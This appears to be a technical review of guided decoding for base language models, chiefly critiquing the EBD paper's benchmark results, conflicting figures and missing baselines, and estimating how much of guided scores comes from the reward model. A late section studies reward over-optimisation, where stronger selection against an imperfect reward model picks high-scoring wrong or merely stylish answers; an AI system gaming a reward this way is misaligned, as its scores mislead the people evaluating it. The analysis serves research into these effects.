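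VGB is slow because even an improved version needs a number of sequential steps roughly proportional to the square of the response length, so 1,000 tokens could take on the order of a million steps. Rohatgi and colleagues tested VGB on small tasks, such as completing strings of brackets and using a 0.5-billion-parameter model to write test cases for a Python function. VGB matched the intended distribution of test-case lengths better than token-level guidance did, but it was no better at matching the distribution of object types. The experiments stopped each walk at its first complete response, a shortcut that the proof does not cover.

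The repair step in the LinkedIn method is a limited kind of backtracking. It can replace only the latest block, so it cannot correct a mistake that becomes visible two blocks later. The other particles offer some protection if at least one of them avoided the mistake and survived resampling.

The protection particles give depends on their number and on the errors in the scores. Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, measure error as the fraction ε by which the score of a partial response can differ from the average score of its next steps. They prove that in the worst case the work any sampler needs grows at least as fast as (1 + ε) to the power of two thirds of the number of steps. At ε = 5%, this factor is about 5 for 48 steps and about 10¹⁴ for 1,000. If ε is inversely proportional to the number of steps, the work SMC needs grows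 only polynomially. Longer blocks reduce the number of steps, but the value can change more in each one.

Golowich and colleagues give a bound on the total variation distance between SMC's output and the target, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap:

$$D\le\sqrt{\frac{H^2\,C\,(\chi^2+1)}{N}}$$

$H$ is the number of blocks, $C$ is the largest factor by which the target raises the probability of any block, $\chi^2$ measures the error in the value function, and $N$ is the number of particles. With 6 blocks, $C=2$ and $\chi^2=1$, the bound for 16 particles is 3, which guarantees nothing. Lowering it to 0.1 would take 14,400 particles. Without lookahead, the number of particles provably has to keep growing with length, though slowly, even when every value estimate is within a constant factor of the truth. However, SMC needs only as many rounds as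 there are blocks, and all the particles in a round can run at once.

These are worst-case results, and accuracy can improve while the approximation gets worse. When Golowich and colleagues made the reward model's scores more extreme on ten Math500 problems, the estimated distance from the target often grew and accuracy often rose with it. They suspect that extreme scores remove wrong partial solutions more effectively but also eliminate some kinds of correct solution. A benchmark gives full credit for any one correct solution, so a high guided score is weak evidence that the sampler came close to the reweighted base model.

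## How far guided decoding raises the scores of base models

Wang and colleagues ran the broadest test of guided decoding on base models, evaluating EBD on five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and six benchmarks. EBD scored higher than direct decoding in all 30 combinations. Some gains are large, but others only raise a model's score to chance, and a few nearly disappear where the paper seems to report the same experiment again.

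### The main results

A program can check answers to three of the benchmarks, GPQA, Math500 and HumanEval. The other three are open-ended. For AlpacaEval 2.0, as Karan and Du describe it, a language model compares each of 805 responses with one from GPT-4-turbo, and the score is the percentage of wins, adjusted for length. MT-Bench rates conversations of several turns from 1 to 10, and WritingBench rates longer pieces of writing.

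The comparison includes direct decoding and power sampling, Karan and Du's method, which uses no reward model. Power sampling raises the base model's distribution over responses to a power, usually 4, and samples from the result, so it favours responses that are already likely under the base model.

EBD's default reward model has 0.6 billion parameters, less than a tenth the size of the base models. Wang and colleagues don't name it, but they also tested versions with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) released reward models built on Qwen3 in the same four sizes. EBD probably uses these models, though nothing in the EBD paper confirms it.

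Each cell below gives the scores under direct decoding, power sampling and EBD, in that order. The first three benchmarks are in percent correct.

| Base model | GPQA | Math500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench | WritingBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | 15.2 / 15.7 / 23.7 | 1.6 / 0.8 / 4.2 | 29.9 / 42.1 / 50.6 | 1.5 / 2.3 / 3.9 | 3.0 / 1.9 / 3.7 | 1.7 / 1.2 / 2.2 |
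| Mistral-7B | 16.7 / 18.2 / 24.1 | 1.0 / 0.6 / 3.2 | 14.7 / 18.9 / 23.2 | 2.2 / 1.6 / 7.2 | 2.9 / 2.3 / 4.2 | 1.9 / 1.2 / 2.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2 / 30.3 / 32.8 | 55.8 / 66.4 / 72.0 | 41.5 / 57.3 / 62.2 | 8.6 / 7.5 / 21.0 | 5.4 / 4.6 / 6.9 | 3.2 / 1.9 / 4.3 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 34.3 / 40.9 / 41.4 | 69.0 / 79.2 / 79.2 | 59.8 / 66.5 / 68.9 | 8.8 / 29.2 / 44.5 | 6.1 / 6.0 / 7.7 | 5.2 / 3.7 / 5.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 30.3 / 26.8 / 34.3 | 36.6 / 46.4 / 70.4 | 31.7 / 41.5 / 56.7 | 14.6 / 12.7 / 28.2 | 6.3 / 4.8 / 7.3 | 3.3 / 1.7 / 4.6 |

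EBD also beat power sampling in 29 of the 30 combinations and tied in the other. Its advantage is clearest on the open-ended benchmarks, where power sampling lowered all five models' MT-Bench and WritingBench scores and EBD raised them. The most striking result is Qwen3-8B-Base's rise from 8.8 to 44.5 on AlpacaEval, but power sampling alone raised its score to 29.2, so the reward model accounts for only part of the gain.

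The paper's averages for the open-ended benchmarks are best ignored because they mostly reflect AlpacaEval, whose percentages are on a much larger scale than the other two scores. For example, power sampling nearly doubled Qwen3-8B-Base's average even though it lowered two of the three scores.

### The time it takes

On the three benchmarks with checkable answers, direct decoding took 6 to 28 seconds per question, depending on the model, and EBD took 66 to 626 seconds, or 8 to 22 times as long. On the open-ended benchmarks, EBD took 205 to 902 seconds, or 20 to 35 times as long. The slowest model, Olmo-3-7B, averaged 626 seconds per question with EBD on the checkable benchmarks. At that rate, the 862 questions in GPQA's Diamond subset, Math500 and HumanEval would take about 150 hours on one A100 GPU, compared with about 7 hours with direct decoding.

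Wang and colleagues generated text with the standard Hugging Face library and without batching, so faster software would shorten all these times.

They emphasise EBD's speed relative to power sampling, which took 2.4 to 17.6 times as long as EBD on the checkable benchmarks. But power sampling was unusually slow in their experiments. It took 36 to 143 times as long as direct decoding, whereas Karan and Du estimate that it generates about 9 times as many tokens for a typical Math500 response. By Karan and Du's formula, this multiple grows with response length and reaches 40 at the limit of 3,072 tokens. Base models that failed to end their responses may account for part of the difference. Mistral-7B, which showed the largest speed-up, is also one of the two models that almost never produced a correct Math500 answer.

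### Two models that reach the level of guessing

On GPQA, where guessing gives 25% on average, guided decoding raised Llama-3-8B from 15.2% to 23.7% and Mistral-7B from 16.7% to 24.1%. The paper appears to have used the 198-question Diamond subset, since nearly all of its GPQA scores correspond to whole numbers of questions out of 198. At that size, a score near 25% has a standard error of about 3 points, so both models began clearly below chance and ended within one standard error of it.

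A model can only score below chance if some of its guesses don't count. If Llama-3-8B guessed at random whenever it gave a usable letter, a score of 15.2% would mean that 61% of its responses contained one, and 23.7% would mean that 95% did. Guidance could therefore have produced the whole gain by getting the model to pick a letter more often. The paper doesn't report valid response rates for GPQA, but its examples fit this explanation. In three of the six GPQA examples for Llama-3-8B, the guided response is only a boxed letter.

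Another of those examples raises a doubt about the marking. The question asks for the product of a chemical reaction, and the answer key gives option C. The guided response names a compound without giving a letter. The paper counts it as correct because, it says, the name matches option C, but the name is identical to the one in option B. For a model that got 47 questions right, each such error adds half a point to the score.

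### Valid answers and right answers on Math500

For Math500, Wang and colleagues do report valid response rates, the share of responses with a boxed answer. They also briefly fine-tuned two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, one on Dolly, a set of general instructions with answers, and the other on a mixed set of 10,000 examples that added school mathematics, science questions and short programs. The last column of the table, accuracy divided by the valid response rate, is calculated from the paper's figures.

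| Model (direct → EBD) | Valid responses | Accuracy | Accuracy per valid answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.2% → 28.5% | 1.6% → 4.2% | 50% → 15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.5% → 31.0% | 1.7% → 2.4% | 49% → 8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B tuned on Dolly | 51.0% → 73.0% | 4.8% → 13.6% | 9% → 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B tuned on the mixed set | 54.0% → 72.0% | 4.6% → 15.0% | 9% → 21% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.2% → 80.9% | 62.8% → 64.8% | 84% → 80% |

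Out of 500 direct responses from Llama-3-8B, 16 had a boxed answer and 8 of those were right. Under EBD, about 142 had a boxed answer and 21 were right, so accuracy per valid answer fell from 50% to 15%. This doesn't mean that the model got worse at mathematics, because the original 16 were probably not typical. A base model may box an answer unprompted mainly when a question resembles a textbook exercise with a worked solution, and those may be the questions it does best on. If it gets about 10% of the other questions right, boxing some 126 more answers would add about 13 correct ones. That would explain the fall in accuracy even if the model is no worse at any question.

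Fine-tuning produced the same pattern without a reward model. Training on Dolly raised Llama-3.1-8B's valid response rate from 3.5% to 51.0% under direct decoding, but accuracy per valid answer fell from 49% to 9%. Another possible explanation for EBD is that the reward model favoured neatly boxed answers whether or not they were right. To separate these explanations, an evaluator could mark the unboxed direct responses by hand and compare the same questions before and after guidance. The paper does neither, and with only 16 valid responses to start from, the 50% figure is very uncertain.

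Wang and colleagues argue that EBD does more than change the format, because accuracy rises along with validity. That is weak support, since accuracy would also rise if EBD only put more answers in boxes. The two fine-tuned models provide better evidence. With the Dolly version, EBD added 22 points of valid responses and 8.8 points of accuracy. If the answers already in boxes stayed the same, 40% of the newly boxed answers must have been right, compared with 9% of the old ones. There is no obvious reason why the questions the model had left unboxed would be so much easier, so it is more likely that EBD replaced some wrong answers with right ones. However, these models had already learned to answer questions, and even with guidance they got only about one problem in seven right.

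### The larger gains of the Qwen and Olmo models

Qwen2.5-7B should be a good test of whether guidance improves the answers themselves, because it boxes most of its answers even without guidance. But the paper reports two different results for it on Math500. Accuracy rises from 55.8% to 72.0% in the main results, and from 62.8% to 64.8% in the comparison of valid response rates.

Whether the answers themselves improved depends on which of these figures is used. The valid response rate rose by 5.7 points. If accuracy per valid answer had stayed constant, this would have raised the main direct score from 55.8% to about 60%, so the other 12 points would have to come from better answers. The higher valid response rate alone could explain the smaller gain of 2 points. A difference in temperature may explain the discrepancy, since Karan and Du also report 62.8% for this model at temperature 0.25.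 The paper doesn't say that the settings differed.

Olmo-3-7B has the largest Math500 gain, from 36.6% to 70.4%, but no published valid response rate. Format alone could explain the whole gain if at least 48% of the direct responses lacked a boxed answer and the boxed answers were right about 70% of the time. This is quite possible, because Olmo's direct responses took more than twice as long to generate as those of any other model on the checkable benchmarks, so many may have run to the token limit. By the same calculation, format alone could explain Qwen3-8B-Base's rise from 69.0% to 79.2% if only 13% of its direct responses lacked a boxed answer.

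Some of the published examples for Qwen3-8B-Base do show substantive errors that the guided response avoids. In one, the model had to add up high powers of a matrix. Under direct decoding, it got a sign wrong in the matrix's characteristic polynomial and never corrected it. Under guided decoding, it multiplied the matrix out, found that its powers repeat, and got the right answer. In another example, the model under direct decoding assumed that two angles add up to 90 degrees, although they lie on a straight line and add up to 180.

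These examples can't show how often this happens. Wang and colleagues call their 30 examples representative, but the guided response is marked correct in all of them. Seven come from Llama-3-8B, which answered 4.2% of Math500 and 23.7% of GPQA correctly with guidance.

HumanEval doesn't require a boxed answer. Its prompts are unfinished programs for the model to continue, which may be why Llama-3-8B scores 29.9% on it under direct decoding and 1.6% on Math500. Guided decoding still raised the scores of all five models, by between 8.5 and 25 points. Some of this gain could again come from the format of the output, because a correct function followed by unrelated text can fail to run.

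### The same model in another laboratory

The comparison with power sampling looks different when compared with the original results of Karan and Du, who tested one of the same models on the same three benchmarks.

| Qwen2.5-7B | Math500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct (Karan and Du) | 49.8 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Direct (Wang and colleagues) | 55.8 | 41.5 | 22.2 |
| Temperature 0.25 (Karan and Du) | 62.8 | 52.4 | 30.3 |
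| Power sampling (Wang and colleagues) | 66.4 | 57.3 | 30.3 |
| Power sampling (Karan and Du) | 70.6 | 62.2 | 31.8 |
| EBD (Wang and colleagues) | 72.0 | 62.2 | 32.8 |

EBD's lead shrinks to seven problems on Math500 and two questions on GPQA when compared with the original figures, and it disappears on HumanEval. Karan and Du also started from lower direct scores on Math500 and HumanEval, so power sampling gained more there in their experiments than EBD did in those of Wang and colleagues. Wang and colleagues write that they ran all sampling methods at temperature 1. Karan and Du found that power sampling works best on reasoning tasks with proposals drawn at temperature 0.25, so the rerun may have lowered its scores.

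Lowering the temperature takes no extra compute and, in Karan and Du's results, gives more than half of the gain from power sampling on each of the three benchmarks. The EBD evaluation has no low-temperature baseline, so its reported gains combine the effect of the reward model with whatever an evaluator would gain by lowering the temperature from 1.

The SMC method of Markovic-Voronov and colleagues scored higher than EBD with Qwen2.5-7B on all three benchmarks, but it uses a different source of reward for each kind of task. It is harder to use one general reward model for everything, including essays, as EBD does.

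### Whether guided models resemble their post-trained versions

Wang and colleagues also claim that EBD moves a base model's behaviour towards that of its post-trained version. They gave 1,000 questions to both models in each of five pairs, scored each answer 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and calculated the correlation between the two models' scores. The average correlation was 0.256 under direct decoding and 0.385 under EBD. The five pairs leave out Qwen3-8B-Base and include Qwen2.5-14B instead. The largest rise was Llama-3-8B's, from 0.112 to 0.307, and the smallest was Qwen2.5-7B's, from 0.297 to 0.379.

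Part of such a rise can come from accuracy alone. Two lists of ones and zeros can only correlate perfectly if they contain the same number of ones. If one model has accuracy $p$ and the other a higher accuracy $q$, the highest possible correlation is

$$r_{\max}=\sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-q)}{q\,(1-p)}}$$

Suppose a post-trained model answers 300 of 1,000 questions correctly, and its base model answers 16 correctly, all among those 300. The correlation between their results is only 0.19. If guidance raises the base model to 42 right answers, again all among the 300, the correlation rises to 0.32. The overlap is as large as it can be in both cases, so the correlation rises only because the base model answers more questions correctly.

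Llama-3-8B scored 1.6% and 4.2% on Math500, but the 30% is an assumption. The paper doesn't give the post-trained models' accuracies on the 1,000 questions or say which benchmarks the questions came from, so readers can't calculate the true ceilings. The ceiling matters less for the Qwen models, whose accuracies are probably closer to those of their post-trained versions. Their correlations also rose less.

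A related problem arises when researchers compare models. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of vision models and people, points out that two observers who are each right 95% of the time agree on 90.5% of items even if their errors are unrelated. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) makes the same point about language models. Correlation avoids this problem because it is zero on average when the errors are unrelated. Both papers discuss error consistency, which is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by the largest possible value of that difference. It doesn't remove the ceiling, however, and in the example above its highest possible value rises from 0.07 to 0.19.

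Another reason for caution is that most models do better on easy questions, so any two models that can answer questions at all will have correlated results. A useful control would be the correlation between the guided Llama-3-8B and the post-trained version of an unrelated model. If guidance raised that correlation just as much, then it made Llama-3-8B more like a competent model in general rather than specifically more like its own post-trained version.

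The measure also records only whether an answer was right, so a response that rambles without answering and a careful solution with a slip in the last line both count as zero. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* proposes a measure that distinguishes different wrong answers and uses the probabilities a model gives to each option, which would come closer to comparing behaviour.

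Wang and colleagues also report that guided base models close much of the gap with post-trained models and sometimes overtake them. However, the researchers gave the base models sixteen scored attempts at each question and decoded the post-trained models directly, with one unscored attempt.

### The size of the reward model

Wang and colleagues conclude that EBD is robust to the size of its reward model. Their results mostly support this on Math500, but not on the other two checkable benchmarks.

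| Decoding | Qwen2.5-7B: Math500 | GPQA | HumanEval | Qwen3-8B-Base: Math500 | GPQA | HumanEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | 55.8 | 22.2 | 41.5 | 69.0 | 34.3 | 59.8 |
| Power sampling | 66.4 | 30.3 | 57.3 | 79.2 | 40.9 | 66.5 |
| EBD, 0.6B (default) | 72.0 | 32.8 | 62.2 | 79.2 | 41.4 | 68.9 |
| EBD, 1.7B | 67.0 | 27.7 | 47.0 | 78.6 | 36.8 | 59.7 |
| EBD, 4B | 72.4 | 32.3 | 52.4 | 79.0 | 35.8 | 60.4 |
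| EBD, 8B | 72.2 | 27.3 | 50.0 | 81.8 | 39.8 | 61.0 |

With Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval scores range from 47.0% to 62.2% depending on the reward model, a difference of 25 problems out of 164. The smallest reward model, which is also the default, scored highest on GPQA, HumanEval and WritingBench for both Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B-Base. With the three larger reward models, EBD scored below power sampling in 11 of the 12 comparisons on GPQA and HumanEval, and Qwen3-8B-Base gained almost nothing on HumanEval from any of these three. EBD's advantage over power sampling on these two benchmarks therefore depends on using the smallest reward model, at least for these two base models, the only ones for which this can be checked from the paper.

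It would be odd if the smallest reward model were really the best judge of code. If the reward models are the Skywork ones, there is some direct evidence that it isn't. Liu, Zeng and colleagues tested how often each model preferred the better of two responses on JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons where guessing gives 50%. On mathematics, all four sizes chose correctly between 80% and 84% of the time, which fits the similar Math500 scores. On code, the 0.6B model was right 59.5% of the time and the larger ones between 66.7% and 73.8%, the reverse of the order one would expect from EBD's results. (The code percentages fit a set of only 42 pairs, so they are rough.)

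Chance probably explains some of the difference. A HumanEval score has a standard error of nearly 4 points, and Wang and colleagues fixed a single random seed and didn't repeat runs to measure the variation. They may also have tuned EBD's settings with the 0.6B model, or run the other sizes under slightly different conditions. Averaged over the four sizes, EBD's gain on HumanEval is 11 points for Qwen2.5-7B instead of 21, and 3 points for Qwen3-8B-Base instead of 9.

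The paper's conclusion extends the claim of robustness to different families of reward model, but the results compare only reward models of different sizes. With Qwen2.5-7B, using the smallest reward model instead of the largest reduces total memory use from 29.6 to 16.4 gigabytes.

### Figures that disagree

The two Math500 results for Qwen2.5-7B are not the only conflict. The paper also reports how EBD performs before and after fine-tuning. The direct scores before fine-tuning are exactly those of Llama-3-8B in the main results, but the EBD scores are lower:

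| Llama-3-8B | GPQA | Math500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | 15.2 | 1.6 | 29.9 | 1.5 |
| EBD, main results | 23.7 | 4.2 | 50.6 | 3.9 |
| EBD, fine-tuning comparison | 17.3 | 3.0 | 47.6 | 1.6 |

With the lower figures, the gain on AlpacaEval almost disappears and the GPQA score stays well below chance. The lower row is labeled "EBD avg.", which the paper doesn't explain. It may be an average over several runs or over the four sizes of reward model. If so, the main results for EBD are better than its average. The fine-tuned models in this comparison are versions of Llama-3.1-8B, so the table may also mix two base models.

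In the same comparison, EBD's HumanEval score falls from 47.6% without fine-tuning to 45.5% with the mixed set. Wang and colleagues infer that fine-tuning harms code generation by suppressing patterns the model learned in pre-training, but the difference is three or four problems, too few to support the inference.

The timings conflict as well. The main efficiency results give an average of 93.5 seconds per question for Qwen2.5-7B on the three checkable benchmarks. The comparison of reward models gives 66.2, 55.5 and 29.6 seconds for the same benchmarks with the default reward model, which are too low to average 93.5 under any weighting. The figures for Qwen3-8B-Base have the same problem.

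Wang and colleagues say they selected β and the number of rounds on a validation set, where the best accuracy was 79.2%. Qwen3-8B-Base's reported score on Math500 is also 79.2%. This may be a coincidence, or the validation set may have been Math500 itself, which would mean they tuned the method on the questions used to test it. Any effect on the scores was probably small, because accuracy changed little for β between 3.0 and 4.5. The effect on the HumanEval results would be larger if they also chose the reward model based on test scores.

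### Missing baselines

The EBD paper's related-work discussion calls Best-of-N and reranking by reward "particularly relevant baselines", but neither appears in the main results. Applying Best-of-N to EBD's four initial responses would have shown how much the twelve rounds of rewriting add, without generating any more text. Best-of-N with about ten responses would have used roughly as much compute as all of EBD. The main results also have no few-shot baseline, in which the prompt includes a few worked examples, although this is a standard way to get a base model to answer in the right form.

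## How much of the score belongs to the reward model

A guided score depends on the reward model as well as the base model, and the reward model may be able to identify the right answer itself. EBD scores 16 responses per question. If a base model picks at random among four options, 16 independent responses will include the right letter 99% of the time, so a reward model that could always identify the right answer could raise the score from 25% to 99%.

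### How much the reward model can decide

For Best-of-N, the reward model's influence has a known limit. Rank the base model's possible responses by reward, and let $u$ be the share of them that score below a given response. For a single draw, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of $N$ draws its density is $Nu^{N-1}$, so if no two responses tie, the KL divergence from the base model is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\int_0^1 Nu^{N-1}\log\big(Nu^{N-1}\big)\,du=\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

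Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that the divergence never exceeds this value. For N = 16, the bound is 1.8 nats, or 2.6 bits. Naming one of four equally likely options takes 2 bits, so Best-of-16 has enough influence to determine a multiple-choice answer.

EBD's limit is higher, at 14 bits, enough to settle seven four-option questions. The reward model first chooses among four responses, which takes 2 bits. EBD then accepts or rejects twelve rewrites, and each decision adds at most 1 bit. There are 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possible sequences of decisions, so EBD can make no outcome more than 16,384 times as likely as under the base model, assuming the cut points don't depend on the response. The real figure must be lower. If EBD accepts about two rewrites in twelve, as in most of the published examples, each decision carries about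 0.65 bits and the total is about 10 bits.

EBD can beat Best-of-16 with the same number of scored responses because it keeps partial progress. Suppose a solution has three steps and the base model gets each one right 20% of the time, so 0.8% of its solutions are fully correct. Even with a perfect reward model, Best-of-16 would solve the problem only 12% of the time. In the best case, where EBD always cut just before the first mistake and the reward model always preferred the response with more correct steps, four samples and twelve rewrites would solve it 71% of the time. The actual rate would be lower because EBD cuts at random points.

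The base model still has to generate every step. If it got one of the three steps right only once in a thousand attempts, 16 responses would almost never contain that step, and even a reward model that could identify the correct solution would be unable to insert it. The reward model's contribution is therefore more limited on long answers. If each token of a 300-token solution leaves half a bit of uncertainty on average, the solution contains 150 bits, and EBD's decisions can settle at most 14 of them. Those 14 may be the ones that determine the score, though, since a benchmark marks only the final answer.

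With Best-of-N, accuracy splits into two factors. The base model determines how often at least one of the N responses is right (pass@N), and the reward model determines how often Best-of-N picks a right response when there is one.

### Arguments for and against crediting the base model

The best argument for crediting the base model is that the score depends heavily on which one is used. With the same default reward model, EBD's accuracy on Math500 ranged from 3.2% for Mistral-7B to 79.2% for Qwen3-8B-Base. If the reward model had supplied most of the answers, that gap would have been smaller.

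Wang and colleagues also combined reward models of four sizes with three Qwen base models, including Qwen2.5-14B. On Math500, the best and worst base models differ by 8.8 points when averaged over the reward models, while the best and worst reward models differ by 2.5 points when averaged over the base models. On GPQA, these gaps are 8.4 and 3.6 points. On HumanEval, both are 9.6 points, so the choice of reward model mattered as much there as the choice of base model. All three base models come from one developer, and the reward models probably do too, so a more varied selection could widen either gap.

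On Math500, a 0.6B reward model does about as well as an 8B one, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that the reward model's knowledge hardly matters. If these are the Skywork models, all four sizes choose the better of two mathematics responses about equally often, 80% to 84% of the time, so we would expect equal scores even if the whole gain came from the reward model's judgement. A small reward model can also be very good. Liu and colleagues report that their 1.7B version outscored the best existing 70B reward model on average.

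Judgement of that quality can do a lot. Take a problem that the base model solves 55.8% of the time, which is Qwen2.5-7B's direct score on Math500. If the reward model picks the right response 80% of the time when exactly one of two is right, the pair solves the problem with probability

$$0.558^2+2\times0.558\times0.442\times0.8=70.6\%$$

EBD's main result for this model is 72.0%. Problems vary in difficulty, and selection doesn't help on those the model always or never solves, so two responses would not be enough in practice. Still, a gain of this size doesn't require any change in what the base model can write.

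A further objection is that the reward model reintroduces the kind of data an evaluator may be testing a base model to avoid. Liu and colleagues trained theirs on 26 million preference pairs, which they selected using human annotators and language-model judges. Developers use the same kind of data for post-training.

Wang and colleagues themselves credit the reward model on some questions. On a question about how the energy spectrum changes in a variant of a nuclear decay, Llama-3-8B with EBD returned only a boxed D, which was correct. They explain that "the reward model provided a strong, unambiguous signal" and call this an advantage on knowledge-retrieval tasks. If so, the knowledge came from the reward model. But Llama-3-8B's overall GPQA score with EBD was 23.7%, about chance, so the default reward model can't have supplied many right answers on that benchmark.

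Guided scores should therefore be interpreted according to the form of the answer. A long, correct solution is good evidence that the base model can produce the reasoning within a few attempts, but a single answer letter is evidence about the base model only if the reward model could not have chosen it unaided.

### When stronger selection lowers accuracy

Reward models make mistakes, and a larger search finds more of them. Suppose a reward model is reliable except that it gives its highest score to one kind of wrong response, which the base model writes once in 1,000 attempts. Best-of-16 would return such a response 1.6% of the time, Best-of-1,000 63% of the time, and Best-of-8,192 almost always. The average reward would keep rising while accuracy fell to nearly zero. Researchers call this reward over-optimisation or reward hacking.

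Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first systematic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A "gold" reward model stood in for human judgement and labelled the comparisons used to train a second, "proxy" reward model. They then optimised against the proxy, by Best-of-N or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score as the output moved away from the original model. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed a curve of the form

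$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. It rises, peaks at $\log d=a/b-1$ and then falls. Larger language models gained less from the same reward model but over-optimised by about as much. A KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance from the original model, which suggests that the KL term in EBD's objective protects against a bad reward mainly by limiting how far the output moves.

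*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) also accounts for the amount of training data. With a 70B gold model and proxies built on 0.6B to 4B models, performance grew roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M,\,K)}$, where $M$ is the number of training comparisons and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. Extra guidance therefore stops helping once $K$ passes about $\log M$. For 26 million comparisons, $\log M$ is 17, while $K$ is at most 1.8 for Best-of-16 and 9.7 for EBD. This only roughly suggests that EBD stops well short of the limit, because the law leaves out constants. EBD's tuning runs are consistent with that, since accuracy was highest with 25 candidates, the most that Wang and colleagues tried.

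For the reward-tilted distribution, there is a simple test of whether more guidance will help. If $A$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

$$\frac{d}{d\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[A]=\mathrm{Cov}_\pi(A,S)$$

Stronger guidance raises accuracy as long as the higher-scoring responses are more often right among those produced at the current strength. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) use a condition of this kind to find the best setting from a sample of true scores. They also prove that, under certain conditions, true quality has at most one turning point as guidance gets stronger. They call this result the inevitability of reward hacking, but the theorem also allows quality to keep rising throughout.

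In their experiments, 44-million-parameter proxies scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. In some runs, true quality rose and then fell. In others, the proxy's scores conflicted with the gold model's from the start, and using no guidance worked best.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) ask in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* when Best-of-N makes the best possible use of an imperfect reward model. Let $p$ be the base model's chance of a right answer and $\varepsilon$ the reward model's typical error on the base model's responses, with rewards between 0 and 1. Leaving out constants, Best-of-N falls short of perfect accuracy by at most

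$$e^{-pN}+\varepsilon\sqrt{N}$$

The first term shrinks as N grows, because a right answer is more likely to be among the draws. The second grows, because more draws expose more of the reward model's errors. The best N is about (1/p)·log(1/ε). With ε = 0.05, this gives about 6 draws and a shortfall of about 0.17 when p = 50%, but 150 draws and a shortfall of about 0.66 when p = 2%. A weak base model therefore needs a much more accurate reward model.

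When answers are simply right or wrong, a well-chosen N comes close to the best guarantee any method can give. It may fall short of that guarantee for finer measures of quality. Huang and colleagues note that the reward-tilted distribution can also fall short, whatever the value of β. In their alternative, a response's weight grows in proportion to how far its reward exceeds a threshold, instead of exponentially.

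The decline can be severe. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) drew up to 512 responses per question from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and selected among them with a reward model called OASST. Accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at N = 512. On a set of hard reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. Many BIG-Bench tasks offer a short list of possible answers, so 1.7% is probably well below what guessing would score, and the selected responses may often have lacked a usable answer. The 0.6B Skywork model, which EBD may have used, did worse than OASST on GSM8K and also declined at large N.

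### Benchmarks marked by a language model

On AlpacaEval, MT-Bench and WritingBench, another language model scores the responses. If it has the same biases as the reward model, guidance can raise the score without improving the answers. Suppose that the reward and the judge's score are both the sum of quality and style, which vary independently and by equal amounts. The response with the highest reward out of 16 would then be, on average, 1.25 standard deviations above the mean in both quality and style, so half of the improvement in the judge's score would come from style.

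The reward model and the benchmarks' judges probably share some preferences, because language-model judges helped select the Skywork training data and such judges also mark these benchmarks. Yu and colleagues give an example of a reward model's preference for long explanations. It ranked a wordy solution to a laundry problem near the top of 1,000 responses, although the solution was wrong and ignored the required answer format. On another question, it ranked a short, correct and properly formatted solution 976th.

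In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied models trained directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. Penalising length did not stop over-optimisation, as measured by GPT-4's preferences, and may have made it worse. If small reward models behave similarly, EBD's 0.6B default is more prone to relying on simple features than the larger versions are.

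Liu and colleagues report that their reward models resist style biases. AlpacaEval 2.0 adjusts for length but not for other features of style, such as headings or a confident tone. Wang and colleagues don't report the lengths of their AlpacaEval responses, so readers can't check whether guidance made them longer.

Preferences shared by the reward model and the judge cannot by themselves explain the AlpacaEval results. The same reward model raised Qwen3-8B-Base's score by 35.7 points and Llama-3-8B's by only 2.3, so the gain depends heavily on what the base model can write. More than half of Qwen3-8B-Base's gain also appeared under power sampling, which uses no reward model, so the remaining 15 points are the most open to doubt. Scoring the same responses with human raters or a judge from an unrelated developer would show how much of that remaining gain holds up. Selecting the longest of several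 responses would show how much length alone raises the score.

### Experiments that would separate the two contributions

The most useful control is a reward that checks only the format, giving 1 to a response with a boxed answer and 0 to any other. Any gain from this reward would require no knowledge of the subject. Wang and colleagues did not run this control, but their figures allow a rough estimate of its effect. Llama-3-8B boxed 3.2% of its direct answers on Math500. If every question had that same chance, ten independent draws would produce at least one boxed answer for 28% of questions. EBD reached 28.5% with similar compute. The chance varies between questions, so ten draws would actually reach less than 28%, but a short script that checks for a box might still reproduce much of the rise in valid responses.

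Yu and colleagues ran something close to a format control. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses to GSM8K questions, without an answer key. The network's error is low for typical responses and high for unusual ones. Selecting the most typical response gave a peak accuracy of 81.3% on GSM8K, higher than the reward model's 79.3%, and combining the two gave 82.6%. On Math500 and the BIG-Bench tasks, selecting by typicality alone did better than the combination.

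In the examples Yu and colleagues examined, typicality favoured correctly formatted answers. Typicality also partly reflects correctness, because common answers are more likely to be right. It depends on what the reward model has learned as well, since the same method peaked at only 77.0% with features from a random network.

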